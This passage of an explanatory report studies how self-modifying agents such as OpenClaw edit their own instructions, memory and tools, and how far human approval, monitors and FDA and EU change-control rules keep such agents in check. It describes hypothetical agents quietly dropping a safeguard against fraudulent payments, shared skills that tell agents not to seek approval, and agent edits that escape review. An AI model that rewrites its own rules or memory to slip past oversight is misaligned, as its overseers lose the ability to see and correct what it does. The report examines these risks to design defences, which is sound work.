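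That case shows why a test score can't replace reading the code, although reading gets harder as versions accumulate. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored worse than their parents, so a reviewer can't assume that every surviving change was an improvement. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding safety and transparency to the criteria for selecting agents. One criterion useful to a supervisor might be whether each tool returns an accurate list of what it changed, which a program could check against the saved files.

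Some later systems relax the restrictions that make these two comparatively easy to review. The Darwin Gödel Machine could not alter its own selection process. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes Hyperagents, a successor that can also edit the procedure it uses to modify itself. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), Live-SWE-Agent changes its tools while working on a task. This suits unusual jobs for which nobody has prepared a tool, but it leaves no pause for a person to review a new tool before the agent uses it. A harness could still save a copy of each new tool before its first run and, until someone has read the tool, let it work only on a duplicate of the clerk's spreadsheet.

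## Agents that edit their own instructions and memory

An agent that keeps a written description of its role and notes on what the user wants can change its behavior by editing one sentence, without adding any tools. Anyone can read the edit, but its effect is hard to check because it depends on the model, the task and everything else the agent has stored. A new tool is easier to check, since a reviewer can run it on a test spreadsheet.

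### How a text file changes what OpenClaw does

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own machines and can reach through messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. It is a persistent agent, meaning that it keeps files from one session to the next. OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* lists the files in its folder, including these:

| File | What it contains | When the agent reads it |
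|---|---|---|
| AGENTS.md | Operating instructions and rules | Every session |
| SOUL.md | Persona, tone and boundaries | Every session |
| MEMORY.md | Long-term memory | Private sessions with the user |
| Daily logs | Notes from each day | Today's and yesterday's, at the start of a session |
| Skills | Instructions for particular kinds of task | When a task calls for them |

According to OpenClaw's *Agent runtime*, at the start of each new session the software copies the agent's instructions, persona and long-term memory into the system prompt, the text a model receives before the user's first message. If the agent notes on Monday that the user dislikes caveats, the model receives that note on Tuesday and may leave out a warning it would have given before, even though the WhatsApp chat looks the same to the user.

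OpenClaw encourages the agent to make these edits. Its *SOUL.md template* ends with "This file is yours to evolve". The template also instructs the agent to tell the user about any change to the file, and OpenClaw's default operating instructions repeat this. But the user is told only if the model complies, because the harness doesn't send the notice. The instruction covers only SOUL.md, so the agent could add a memory or a skill without telling the user. The agent can also edit both files that contain the instruction.

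Even a user who opens the files may be mistaken about which instructions the model received. If MEMORY.md grows too long, OpenClaw leaves the file intact but shortens the copy that goes into the prompt. A clerk could read a rule in the file about checking new bank details, although the model never received that rule. A command shows the size of both versions, but the clerk would have to suspect a difference before thinking to run it.

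People share skills publicly, so a skill can also contain instructions that neither the user nor the agent wrote. Sanko and Tian (2026), in *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask*, found that about one in seventeen of 1.53 million shared skills reduces human approval. When two skills have the same name, OpenClaw uses the one in the agent's own folder instead of the one that came with the software, so a skill with a familiar name can contain new instructions.

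### Tallam's five layers

Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, divides the parts of an agent that can change into five layers:

1. *Pretraining* gives the underlying model its general knowledge and abilities.
2. *Post-training alignment* shapes its default behaviour, including what it refuses to do.
3. *Self-narrative* is the written description of the agent's role, such as SOUL.md.
4. *Memory* is what the agent stores, and how it decides what is worth keeping.
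5. *Weight-level adaptation* changes the model's weights, the numbers that training sets, while the agent is in use.

Editing the self-description changes an instruction, while training new weights changes the model that interprets every instruction. Tallam worries most about a series of small, reasonable edits that together produce behaviour nobody approved, as when the invoice assistant moved a button, merged two tools and relaxed a rule.

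To compare the layers, Tallam proposes a score for how hard each one is to govern:

governance load = rate of change × effect on later behaviour × (1 − reversibility) ÷ (observability + 0.05)

Each quantity runs from 0 to 1, and the 0.05 prevents division by zero. The values below are Tallam's illustrations, not measurements.

| Layer | Rate of change | Effect on later behaviour | Reversibility | Observability | Load |
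|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Post-training alignment | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Self-narrative | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Memory | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Weight-level adaptation | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.90 |

For memory, the calculation is 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.65 ÷ 0.60, or about 0.61. The self-description changes most often but has the lowest load, because people can easily read and restore it. A firm that reviews only the self-description would miss the layers that need review more. Memory is harder to oversee because a reviewer can read a stored note without knowing how much it will influence a later decision.

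Tallam chose the numbers, so the ranking can't count as evidence. Memory scores about 25 times as high as the self-description. A factor of 13 in that difference comes from Tallam's assumption that 95% of a change to the self-description is reversible, compared with 35% of a change to memory. The ranking therefore depends heavily on whether restoring a self-description also restores the agent's behaviour.

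### An experiment with a restored self-description

Tallam tested this with GPT-4.1 mini. The edit changed the agent's self-description from one that called for careful answers that admitted uncertainty to one that called for short, decisive answers with few caveats. In a memory phase, the agent received messages from a user who valued speed and decided whether to store them. One message, for example, asked it to remember that momentum mattered more than completeness. Tallam then restored the original description but kept the memory.

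The agent answered five questions in each condition, including what a finance team should do about an unusual payment request just below the amount that triggers a manual check. A second model, GPT-4.1, scored the answers on a scale of 1 to 7.

| Self-description and memory | Decisive, low-caveat trait | Awareness of uncertainty | Match with current self-description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, no memory | 2.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
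| Edited, no memory | 7.0 | 4.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited, with memory | 7.0 | 3.8 | 7.0 |
| Original restored, memory kept | 5.4 | 4.0 | 3.6 |

The share of the change in the trait that remained after Tallam restored the description was

(5.4 − 2.0) ÷ (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68

or about two-thirds. Awareness of uncertainty recovered even less, from 3.8 to 4.0, so about 94% of that loss remained. For someone overseeing payments this matters more than the tone of the answers, because an expression of doubt is often what prompts a person to look. Anyone who read the restored description would also have been misled, since the answers matched it much less well than before.

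The experiment used one model family, five tasks and a model as judge, so the 0.68 is not a general estimate. The agent's earlier behaviour did not return when the file was restored, but the design leaves the cause unclear. The user's messages explicitly asked for speed, so an agent that remembered them may have been doing what the user wanted. Tallam did not test an agent that received the same messages under the original description. If that agent had also scored 5.4, the edited description would have contributed nothing to the lasting change.

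If restoring the description reverses only 32% of its effect, the description's governance load rises from 0.02 to 0.32. That is no longer negligible, though it is still below the 0.61 for memory.

Tallam's second test ran GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 on ten tasks, without a judge model. It measured how much each answer differed in meaning from one given under the original conditions. After Tallam restored the description, the difference was still nearly 80% as large as before, on average, for both models. But the memory in this test was a fixed set of 50 technical questions and answers, which the edited description could not have shaped. Tallam accepts that the result may show only that extra text in a prompt changes the answers.

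With the original description in place, GPT-4o mini's answers averaged 1,580 characters without the 50 items and 575 with them, although none of the items concerned the tasks. A reviewer who read the items in advance would have had little reason to expect answers about a third as long.

### Why undoing one edit may not be enough

Suppose the invoice assistant's role description includes the line "raise any doubt about a payment", and the agent changes it to "keep payments moving". Over the next three weeks, it stores a note that the clerk dislikes questions about bank details and writes a month-end skill that leaves those questions out. The clerk finds the edited line and restores the original, but the note and the skill are still there. When the fraudulent €8,000 invoice arrives with new bank details, the agent may still pay it without asking.

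The clerk could restore the whole folder instead. OpenClaw recommends keeping it in git, a program that records versions of files, and sets this up in new folders if git is installed. If somebody saved a version from before the edit, restoring it would remove both the note and the skill. But it would not reverse a payment or remove the conversation records and skills that OpenClaw keeps outside the folder. A session already in progress might also keep using the edited text, because the agent receives the files when a session starts.

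A full restoration also deletes three weeks of useful notes, such as a supplier's corrected address. To remove only the affected notes, the clerk would need to know where each one came from and which role description was in force when the agent wrote it. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on persistent agents, found that published work covers how to change memories and trace their sources more often than who has authority over them or how to recover from a bad one.

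OpenClaw's *Dreaming* describes a background process, off by default, that moves important notes into long-term memory. Before it rewrites the memory file, OpenClaw saves the previous version. It also gives the source of each newly moved note and writes a short summary of what it added, merged or replaced. These are the records a user needs to inspect a change. However, the agent is also encouraged to write down lasting facts during ordinary work, without waiting for this process.

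Tallam recommends comparing an agent's behaviour over time as well as reviewing individual edits. The clerk could keep ten old invoices, including three that the agent should question, and run them through a test copy of the agent after each change or restoration. If the agent questioned only one, the clerk would know that something was wrong without finding the sentence responsible. The test covers only situations somebody thought to include, and an agent that remembers earlier tests might recognise the invoices.

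### How often people catch a bad request

The best data on how people supervise agents cover actions, such as running a command, not edits to memory. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined Claude Code, a programming agent that at the time asked for approval of each action by default. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approval in about 20% of sessions. Among people with 750 sessions, this rose to more than 40%.

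Experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. A turn runs from the user's message until the agent stops. Anthropic interprets this as experienced people no longer checking every step and intervening when something goes wrong, which is plausible. But people who have turned off approvals can no longer reject an action at a prompt, so they need to interrupt more often just to keep the same control.

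People most often interrupted the agent to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%), or because it was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). They can notice such problems while the agent works, but they may see no sign of a misleading note in its memory.

Asking for approval every time does not solve this. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so that figure alone doesn't show carelessness. In a separate study, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a programming task and replace one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

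The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer with real files. Each saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been quicker to click from the start. Still, given a catch rate of 13.6% for commands chosen to look dangerous, users seem unlikely to catch a harmful line added to memory when the prompt is as routine as "Update memory file?".

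Anthropic now uses an automatic check by default on most of its plans. In the same study, the check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. It looks for actions that are destructive, irreversible or directed outside the user's own environment. A new line in a local memory file is usually none of these, so such a check would probably let it through. It could still block a dangerous command that the line led to later. But if the line causes the agent to stop asking about new bank details, harm could follow without a suspicious command for the check to block.

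Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented, a higher rate than for individual permissions. This doesn't prove that people read plans more carefully, because plans involve more matters of taste and rejecting one may only mean asking for a revision. Still, it suggests that an agent could present a change of role better by showing the old and new wording together with a case it would now handle differently, such as "I will no longer ask about new bank details from existing suppliers". The clerk would be more likely to see this than a change listed in a settings panel, given how rarely participants used Maru's.

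### What people miss while watching an agent

A person can also supervise an agent by watching its screen. Tang, Chen and colleagues (*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, 2025) tested this on websites with manipulative designs, such as a box already ticked to share personal data. Each of 22 participants completed eight tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses web pages, on eight others. They supervised by watching recordings of Operator, which they could pause or skip. They did not know the study was about manipulation.

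With the agent, people avoided the manipulation more often in 10 of the 16 designs, equally often in four and less often in two. Avoidance rose from 33% to 80% for the pre-ticked box. It fell from 40% to 25% for a page that falsely suggested users had to register, but each result covers only ten to twelve people, so this is a difference of one person.

Some of the benefit probably came from Operator, which was the most cautious of six agents in an earlier test and paused at several of the manipulative designs to ask for confirmation. Participants also helped by ending tasks when the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms without scrolling through them. They could do this without recognising the manipulation.

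Participants said they had not noticed a manipulative design 66% of the time when supervising the agent, slightly more often than when working alone (59%). Several had looked only at the product the agent chose. "I did not even see other ones," one said. Thirteen of the 22 had to guess the agent's reasons, because the display showed only its actions.

A clerk watching the invoice assistant would have the same difficulty, and would be even less likely to guess that a note from three weeks ago was the reason. Tang and colleagues suggest marking on the page what the agent inspected and which options it considered. For a persistent agent, the harness could also list the stored notes in the prompt. That list would be accurate because the harness assembles the prompt, but it would not show which note affected what the agent did.

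### Letting users rewrite what the model remembers

Users can also edit the memory. In an ordinary chat, correcting a mistake adds a message and leaves the mistake in place, so the model keeps receiving both. In *Mutable Transcripts*, Barry and Hines (2026) built a chat program with an "Edit History" mode. The user types a request such as "Sorry, I meant Iceland, not Ireland", and the model rewrites the whole conversation, including its own earlier answers. The new version replaces the old one on the screen and in the model's next input.

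Seventeen people did three tasks with and without this mode: correcting an earlier fact, adding a constraint and removing an outdated topic. They rated the editable version better on all five measures. They found the conversation cleaner, could more easily tell which assumptions were in force, felt more confident that the chatbot would follow those assumptions, found it easier to make corrections and were less inclined to start again. Fifteen said they would probably use such a feature.

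In three sample conversations, later corrections had superseded an average of 71% of the text in the ordinary version. The edited versions had half as many messages. This is a good example of a change that makes a system easier to follow, because the user reads the same text the model will use.

The evidence is limited to participants' impressions from short, scripted tasks, and 15 of the 17 participants were technology professionals. The study did not test whether participants could predict the model's later answers or would notice a mistake in the rewritten text. The program also edits only one conversation, whereas a persistent agent's notes and skills affect many conversations.

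The user requests the edit, but the model carries it out, and the prompt lets it change, delete or add any message it needs to. Suppose the clerk asks the invoice assistant to remove an old discussion about a supplier. The model might also delete the message in which the clerk rejected the supplier's new bank details, and nothing in the remaining conversation would show that it was missing.

Some participants also complained that overwriting removed information they might have wanted later. They asked for version histories and a view of the differences between the old and new text. Barry and Hines also suggest previews and an undo function, and warn that an editable history may be unsuitable where people need a permanent record, as in an audit. A payment system could keep both an edited conversation for the model to work from and an original that neither the clerk nor the agent can change.

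## US and EU rules for AI products that change after approval

A firm can decide what its office agent may change, but the maker of an AI medical device has to agree such changes with a regulator. Suppose a company sells software that sounds an alarm when a patient in intensive care becomes unstable. Retraining it on data from more patients could make it more accurate, but the regulator would not have examined the retrained version. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) deals with this through a predetermined change control plan, in which the manufacturer describes future changes when it applies to sell the device. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

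### What a change plan contains

Congress created the legal basis in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The law isn't limited to AI, but the FDA has written separate guidance for AI devices. Yoo's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025) dates the current version to 18 August 2025. Like the FDA's December 2024 version of the same guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends a plan in three parts:

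- The *description of modifications* lists each planned change. The 2024 version also asks how often updates will happen, whether software or people will install them, and whether every hospital will get the same one.
- The *modification protocol* explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and install the update. It sets the pass marks in advance. If a change misses them, the manufacturer records the failure and does not install it.
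- The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of each change, first separately and then together.

The FDA also asks manufacturers how one change affects another and what all the changes do together. Asking the same about the invoice assistant's three edits would have helped a reviewer.

The guidance is a set of recommendations, but an authorised plan is binding. If a manufacturer departs from the plan, the device generally becomes illegal to sell, and the FDA can seize it.

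### A change inside the plan and one outside it

In one of the FDA's examples, the plan for intensive-care software allows the manufacturer to retrain the model to reduce false alarms, as long as its sensitivity (the share of real episodes it detects) stays within a set margin of the original device's.

The FDA leaves the numbers blank, so suppose that the original detects 90% of episodes and the margin is 3 percentage points. The manufacturer tests each version on 2,000 episodes. The original detects 1,800 and the retrained model 1,790, a drop of half a point. The manufacturer also has to allow for chance. If the two versions were tested on different patients, the margin of error at 95% confidence would be

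1.96 × √(0.900 × 0.100 ÷ 2,000 + 0.895 × 0.105 ÷ 2,000) ≈ 0.019

or 1.9 points. The true drop is therefore unlikely to exceed 2.4 points, and the model passes. With 1,000 episodes per version and the same detection rates, the drop could be as large as 3.2 points, and the model would fail. If it passes and false alarms have fallen significantly, the manufacturer can install it, update the labelling and tell users.

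Comparing each update with the original device keeps small losses from adding up over time. If each update were allowed to lose 3 percentage points compared with the one before, five updates could take sensitivity from 90% to 75% without any of them failing. The U.S. Code has a similar safeguard. A company that seeks clearance by showing that its device is equivalent to an existing one must compare it with a version the FDA cleared or approved, not one the manufacturer later changed under a plan.

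In the FDA's second scenario, the manufacturer retrains the model and finds that it can now also predict instability before it begins, while sensitivity and false alarms stay the same. The manufacturer wants to advertise the new ability, but doing so requires a new application because the plan contains no method for testing predictions. Even a change listed in the plan can fall outside it. In another example, the maker of ventilator software retrains its model as planned but has to use a different reference standard from the one in the protocol, so it must apply again.

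An updated monitor can stay within a limit on overall sensitivity and still miss episodes that a nurse has learned to expect it to catch. The old and new versions could each detect 90% of episodes but miss different patients. In the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, this kind of update made teams perform worse. The FDA suggests that manufacturers consider rerunning earlier patients' data on an updated model and telling users about clinically important differences. This would reveal such cases, but the FDA does not require it.

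### What the manufacturer tells users

Section 515C lets the FDA require labelling for using a device safely as it changes, and notification if the device does not work as intended under the plan. For AI devices, the FDA recommends that the labelling mention the plan and warn that updates may change the device's performance, inputs or use. After an update, the labelling should describe what changed, how the manufacturer made the change and how well the device now performs. It should also explain how users will hear about changes, for example through a version history. The FDA advises against labelling that describes changes the user's version does not yet have.

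Users have less assurance that they can control the updates. The FDA lists questions for manufacturers to consider, including whether users can decline an update, how they will see which version produced a result, and whether there is a procedure for returning devices to an earlier version. A manufacturer may have a good reason not to let users decline, since a hospital that refused an update could be left with a known fault. The case for showing the version is stronger, because a change control plan can allow software to adapt differently at each hospital, and a nurse who works at two of them might use two versions of the same monitor in one week.

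### Changes to the user interface

The 2024 guidance describes three kinds of change that may suit a plan: improved performance, new inputs or compatible equipment, and some changes in use, such as use in a particular group of patients. The list does not include interface changes, but the FDA does not present it as complete. FDA (2024), a draft for medical devices in general, addresses interface changes more directly. According to JD Supra's *FDA promotes pre-approval for changes to devices, LDTs via PCCPs*, the draft allows minor interface changes in plans for devices that need premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding route, if the manufacturer adequately controls the risks.

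A plan does not automatically include human-factors testing, in which researchers watch people use a device to see where they go wrong. Under the guidance, manufacturers consider whether testing on stored data is enough or whether someone needs to use the device, and how they may need to address "clinical usability". Other FDA requirements may still make human-factors testing necessary, depending on the device and the change. The tests in the intensive-care example would not be a substitute, because they measure the software's sensitivity and false-alarm rate, which would not change if an update moved the button that silences the alarm.

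### A plan in use

Medical Device Network put the number of AI devices authorised by the FDA at 1,250 during 2025, but this total does not separate those with plans from those without. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes a plan in use for Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose the lung disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis. Under this plan, the retrained version had to meet the same targets as the original for sensitivity and for specificity, the share of people without the disease whom it correctly identifies. No patient's data could appear in both the training and test sets. The developers also had to show that the new version was not meaningfully worse than the previous one for particular groups of patients.

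Fibresolve's model was locked, meaning it did not keep learning while doctors used it, so its developers could test the finished version before releasing it. The FDA will also consider plans for software that updates itself, and suggests that manufacturers set "guardrails" on what such updates can change.

### The EU AI Act

The EU has a similar exception for systems that its AI Act classes as high-risk. Before putting such a system on the market, the provider (usually the developer) needs a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. Four articles of the Act deal with oversight and later changes.

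| Article | What it does |
|---|---|
| 3(23) | Defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or alters the system's intended purpose |
| 13 | Requires instructions for deployers, the organisations that use the system, including any changes planned at the first assessment and the measures for human oversight |
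| 14 | Requires a design that lets people monitor the system, interpret and override its output, and stop it |
| 43(4) | Requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, but exempts changes to a system that keeps learning if the provider predetermined and documented them at the first assessment |

A change that affects compliance with the human oversight requirement can count as a substantial modification. If an unplanned update moved a stop button so far into a menu that the overseer couldn't reach it in time, the update would appear to be a substantial modification even if the system remained just as accurate. Planning the move in advance would not make it acceptable, because the system would still have to comply with Article 14. The Act therefore gives providers a clearer reason to assess interface changes than the FDA's list of suitable modifications does, provided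 they recognise the effect on oversight.

*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act does not specify how much detail a provider must give about planned changes. It is unclear whether stating a general intention to improve accuracy would be enough, or the provider would need to set out tests and limits, as in an FDA plan.

Under the Act's original timetable, these obligations were to apply from 2 August 2026 to listed uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the two dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. The Act's consolidated text gives the dates now in force.

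### Changes that nobody can list in advance

The EU is also considering change plans for its separate law on medical devices. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* argues that such plans cover only changes that a manufacturer can anticipate when it applies, and that anticipating changes is often impossible for innovative AI devices. The alternative is repeated assessment, which is so expensive that manufacturers often sell devices whose AI never changes.

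An agent that writes its own tools is a harder case, because nobody knows when the application is filed which tools it will write. A plan that contains only the line "the agent may create new tools" is too vague to test.

Neither law requires companies to list every change. Under the US rules, a manufacturer can document a sufficiently minor change instead of filing a new application. The EU definition leaves out unplanned changes that affect neither compliance nor the system's purpose. But somebody has to decide whether a change is minor before it takes effect, and nobody does so when an agent edits its own memory overnight and uses the new note the next morning.

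Sometimes there is no distinct change to assess. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. FDA Law Blog's *Regulating a Moving Target* explains that these devices may change continuously, or their performance may drift without any particular modification. The discussion paper suggests testing them regularly against benchmarks and having clinicians check samples of their output. Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach* adds that monitoring may need to cover the underlying foundation model as well as the manufacturer's own. A device maker could have to deal with an update from the model's supplier even if it keeps its own software the same.

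The paper also proposes basing the level of scrutiny partly on how independently a device acts, from giving information to acting without supervision. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) says the paper is not guidance and proposes no policy change. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the paper drew more than 500 comments, with competing views on how to regulate these devices.

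### Fixing the limits instead of the changes

A regulator or a firm could instead set requirements that apply whatever the system changes, covering the agent's permissions, its minimum performance and the controls that must keep working.

Some of the FDA's examples already take this form. One plan allows software that analyses skin lesions to run on phones and tablets that the plan does not name, as long as their cameras meet a minimum specification and the software still performs well enough in tests the plan describes. Another allows a manufacturer to speed up software that highlights possible cancers if its sensitivity and specificity stay above a set level.

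The FDA's plans and the EU's high-risk rules would not normally apply to the invoice assistant, because it is not a medical device and paying suppliers is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The firm could still choose to use the same method.

Permissions are the easiest limit to enforce because software outside the agent can do it, like the harness in Agent S4 or a payment system that requires the clerk's approval above €1,000. But a fraudster could send nine invoices for €890 each and collect €8,010 without the clerk seeing them. To prevent this, the firm would also have to think of limiting the total paid to each bank account beforehand. Fixed limits therefore still require the firm to anticipate ways of losing money, but not how an agent might rewrite itself. Anticipating losses is easier because accountants have long experience of payment fraud.

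Performance limits require a good set of tests. Suppose the firm wants to be 95% confident that the agent misses fewer than 1% of changed bank details. If the agent makes no mistakes on *n* randomly chosen test invoices with changed details, the firm needs

0.99^*n* ≤ 0.05

which is true once *n* reaches 299. A computer could run that many invoices before each new version goes into use. If the firm keeps using the same ones, though, the agent's tools and notes may come to fit the test without working as well on new invoices. The FDA raises a similar concern about reusing test data. The agent also has to stay the same between the test and the next update, so the firm would give up the benefit of an agent that adapts in the middle of a job.

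A protected control needs a rule about what it does as well as where it appears. Keeping the hold button in place would not have made up for the merged payment tools. The firm could require the payment system to wait three hours after a payment appears on the clerk's list before sending it, and to cancel the payment if the clerk presses "hold" during that time. A program could test this rule with whatever tools the agent has built.

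| What the agent does | With a list of planned changes | With fixed limits |
|---|---|---|
| Moves the hold button into a side menu | Needs approval unless the firm planned and tested the move | Cannot do it, because the button is outside the part of the screen that the agent can redraw |
| Merges the two payment tools | Needs approval unless the firm planned the merger | Can do it, but the payment system still waits three hours |
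| Decides to ask only about large invoices from new suppliers | Needs approval unless the firm planned the new rule | Can edit its instructions, but the payment system still requires approval above €1,000 |
| Saves a note that the clerk dislikes questions about bank details | Needs approval if anyone recognises that the note matters | Can save it, but the firm has to catch any harm by testing the agent again |

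The limits would protect the clerk's ability to stop a large payment better than a list of changes would, because they also cover edits that nobody expected. But they would be less help in predicting the agent's behaviour. After saving the note, the agent might stop questioning new bank details on a €900 invoice, and the clerk would have no reason to expect this.

The firm may be able to accept that uncertainty if it caps what the agent can pay without approval at, say, €2,000 a month, because it would then know in advance the most it could lose on those payments. A hospital can't limit its losses in the same way. An intensive-care monitor could stay within its permitted sensitivity after an update and still miss an episode that the previous version would have detected, and the patient could die as a result.
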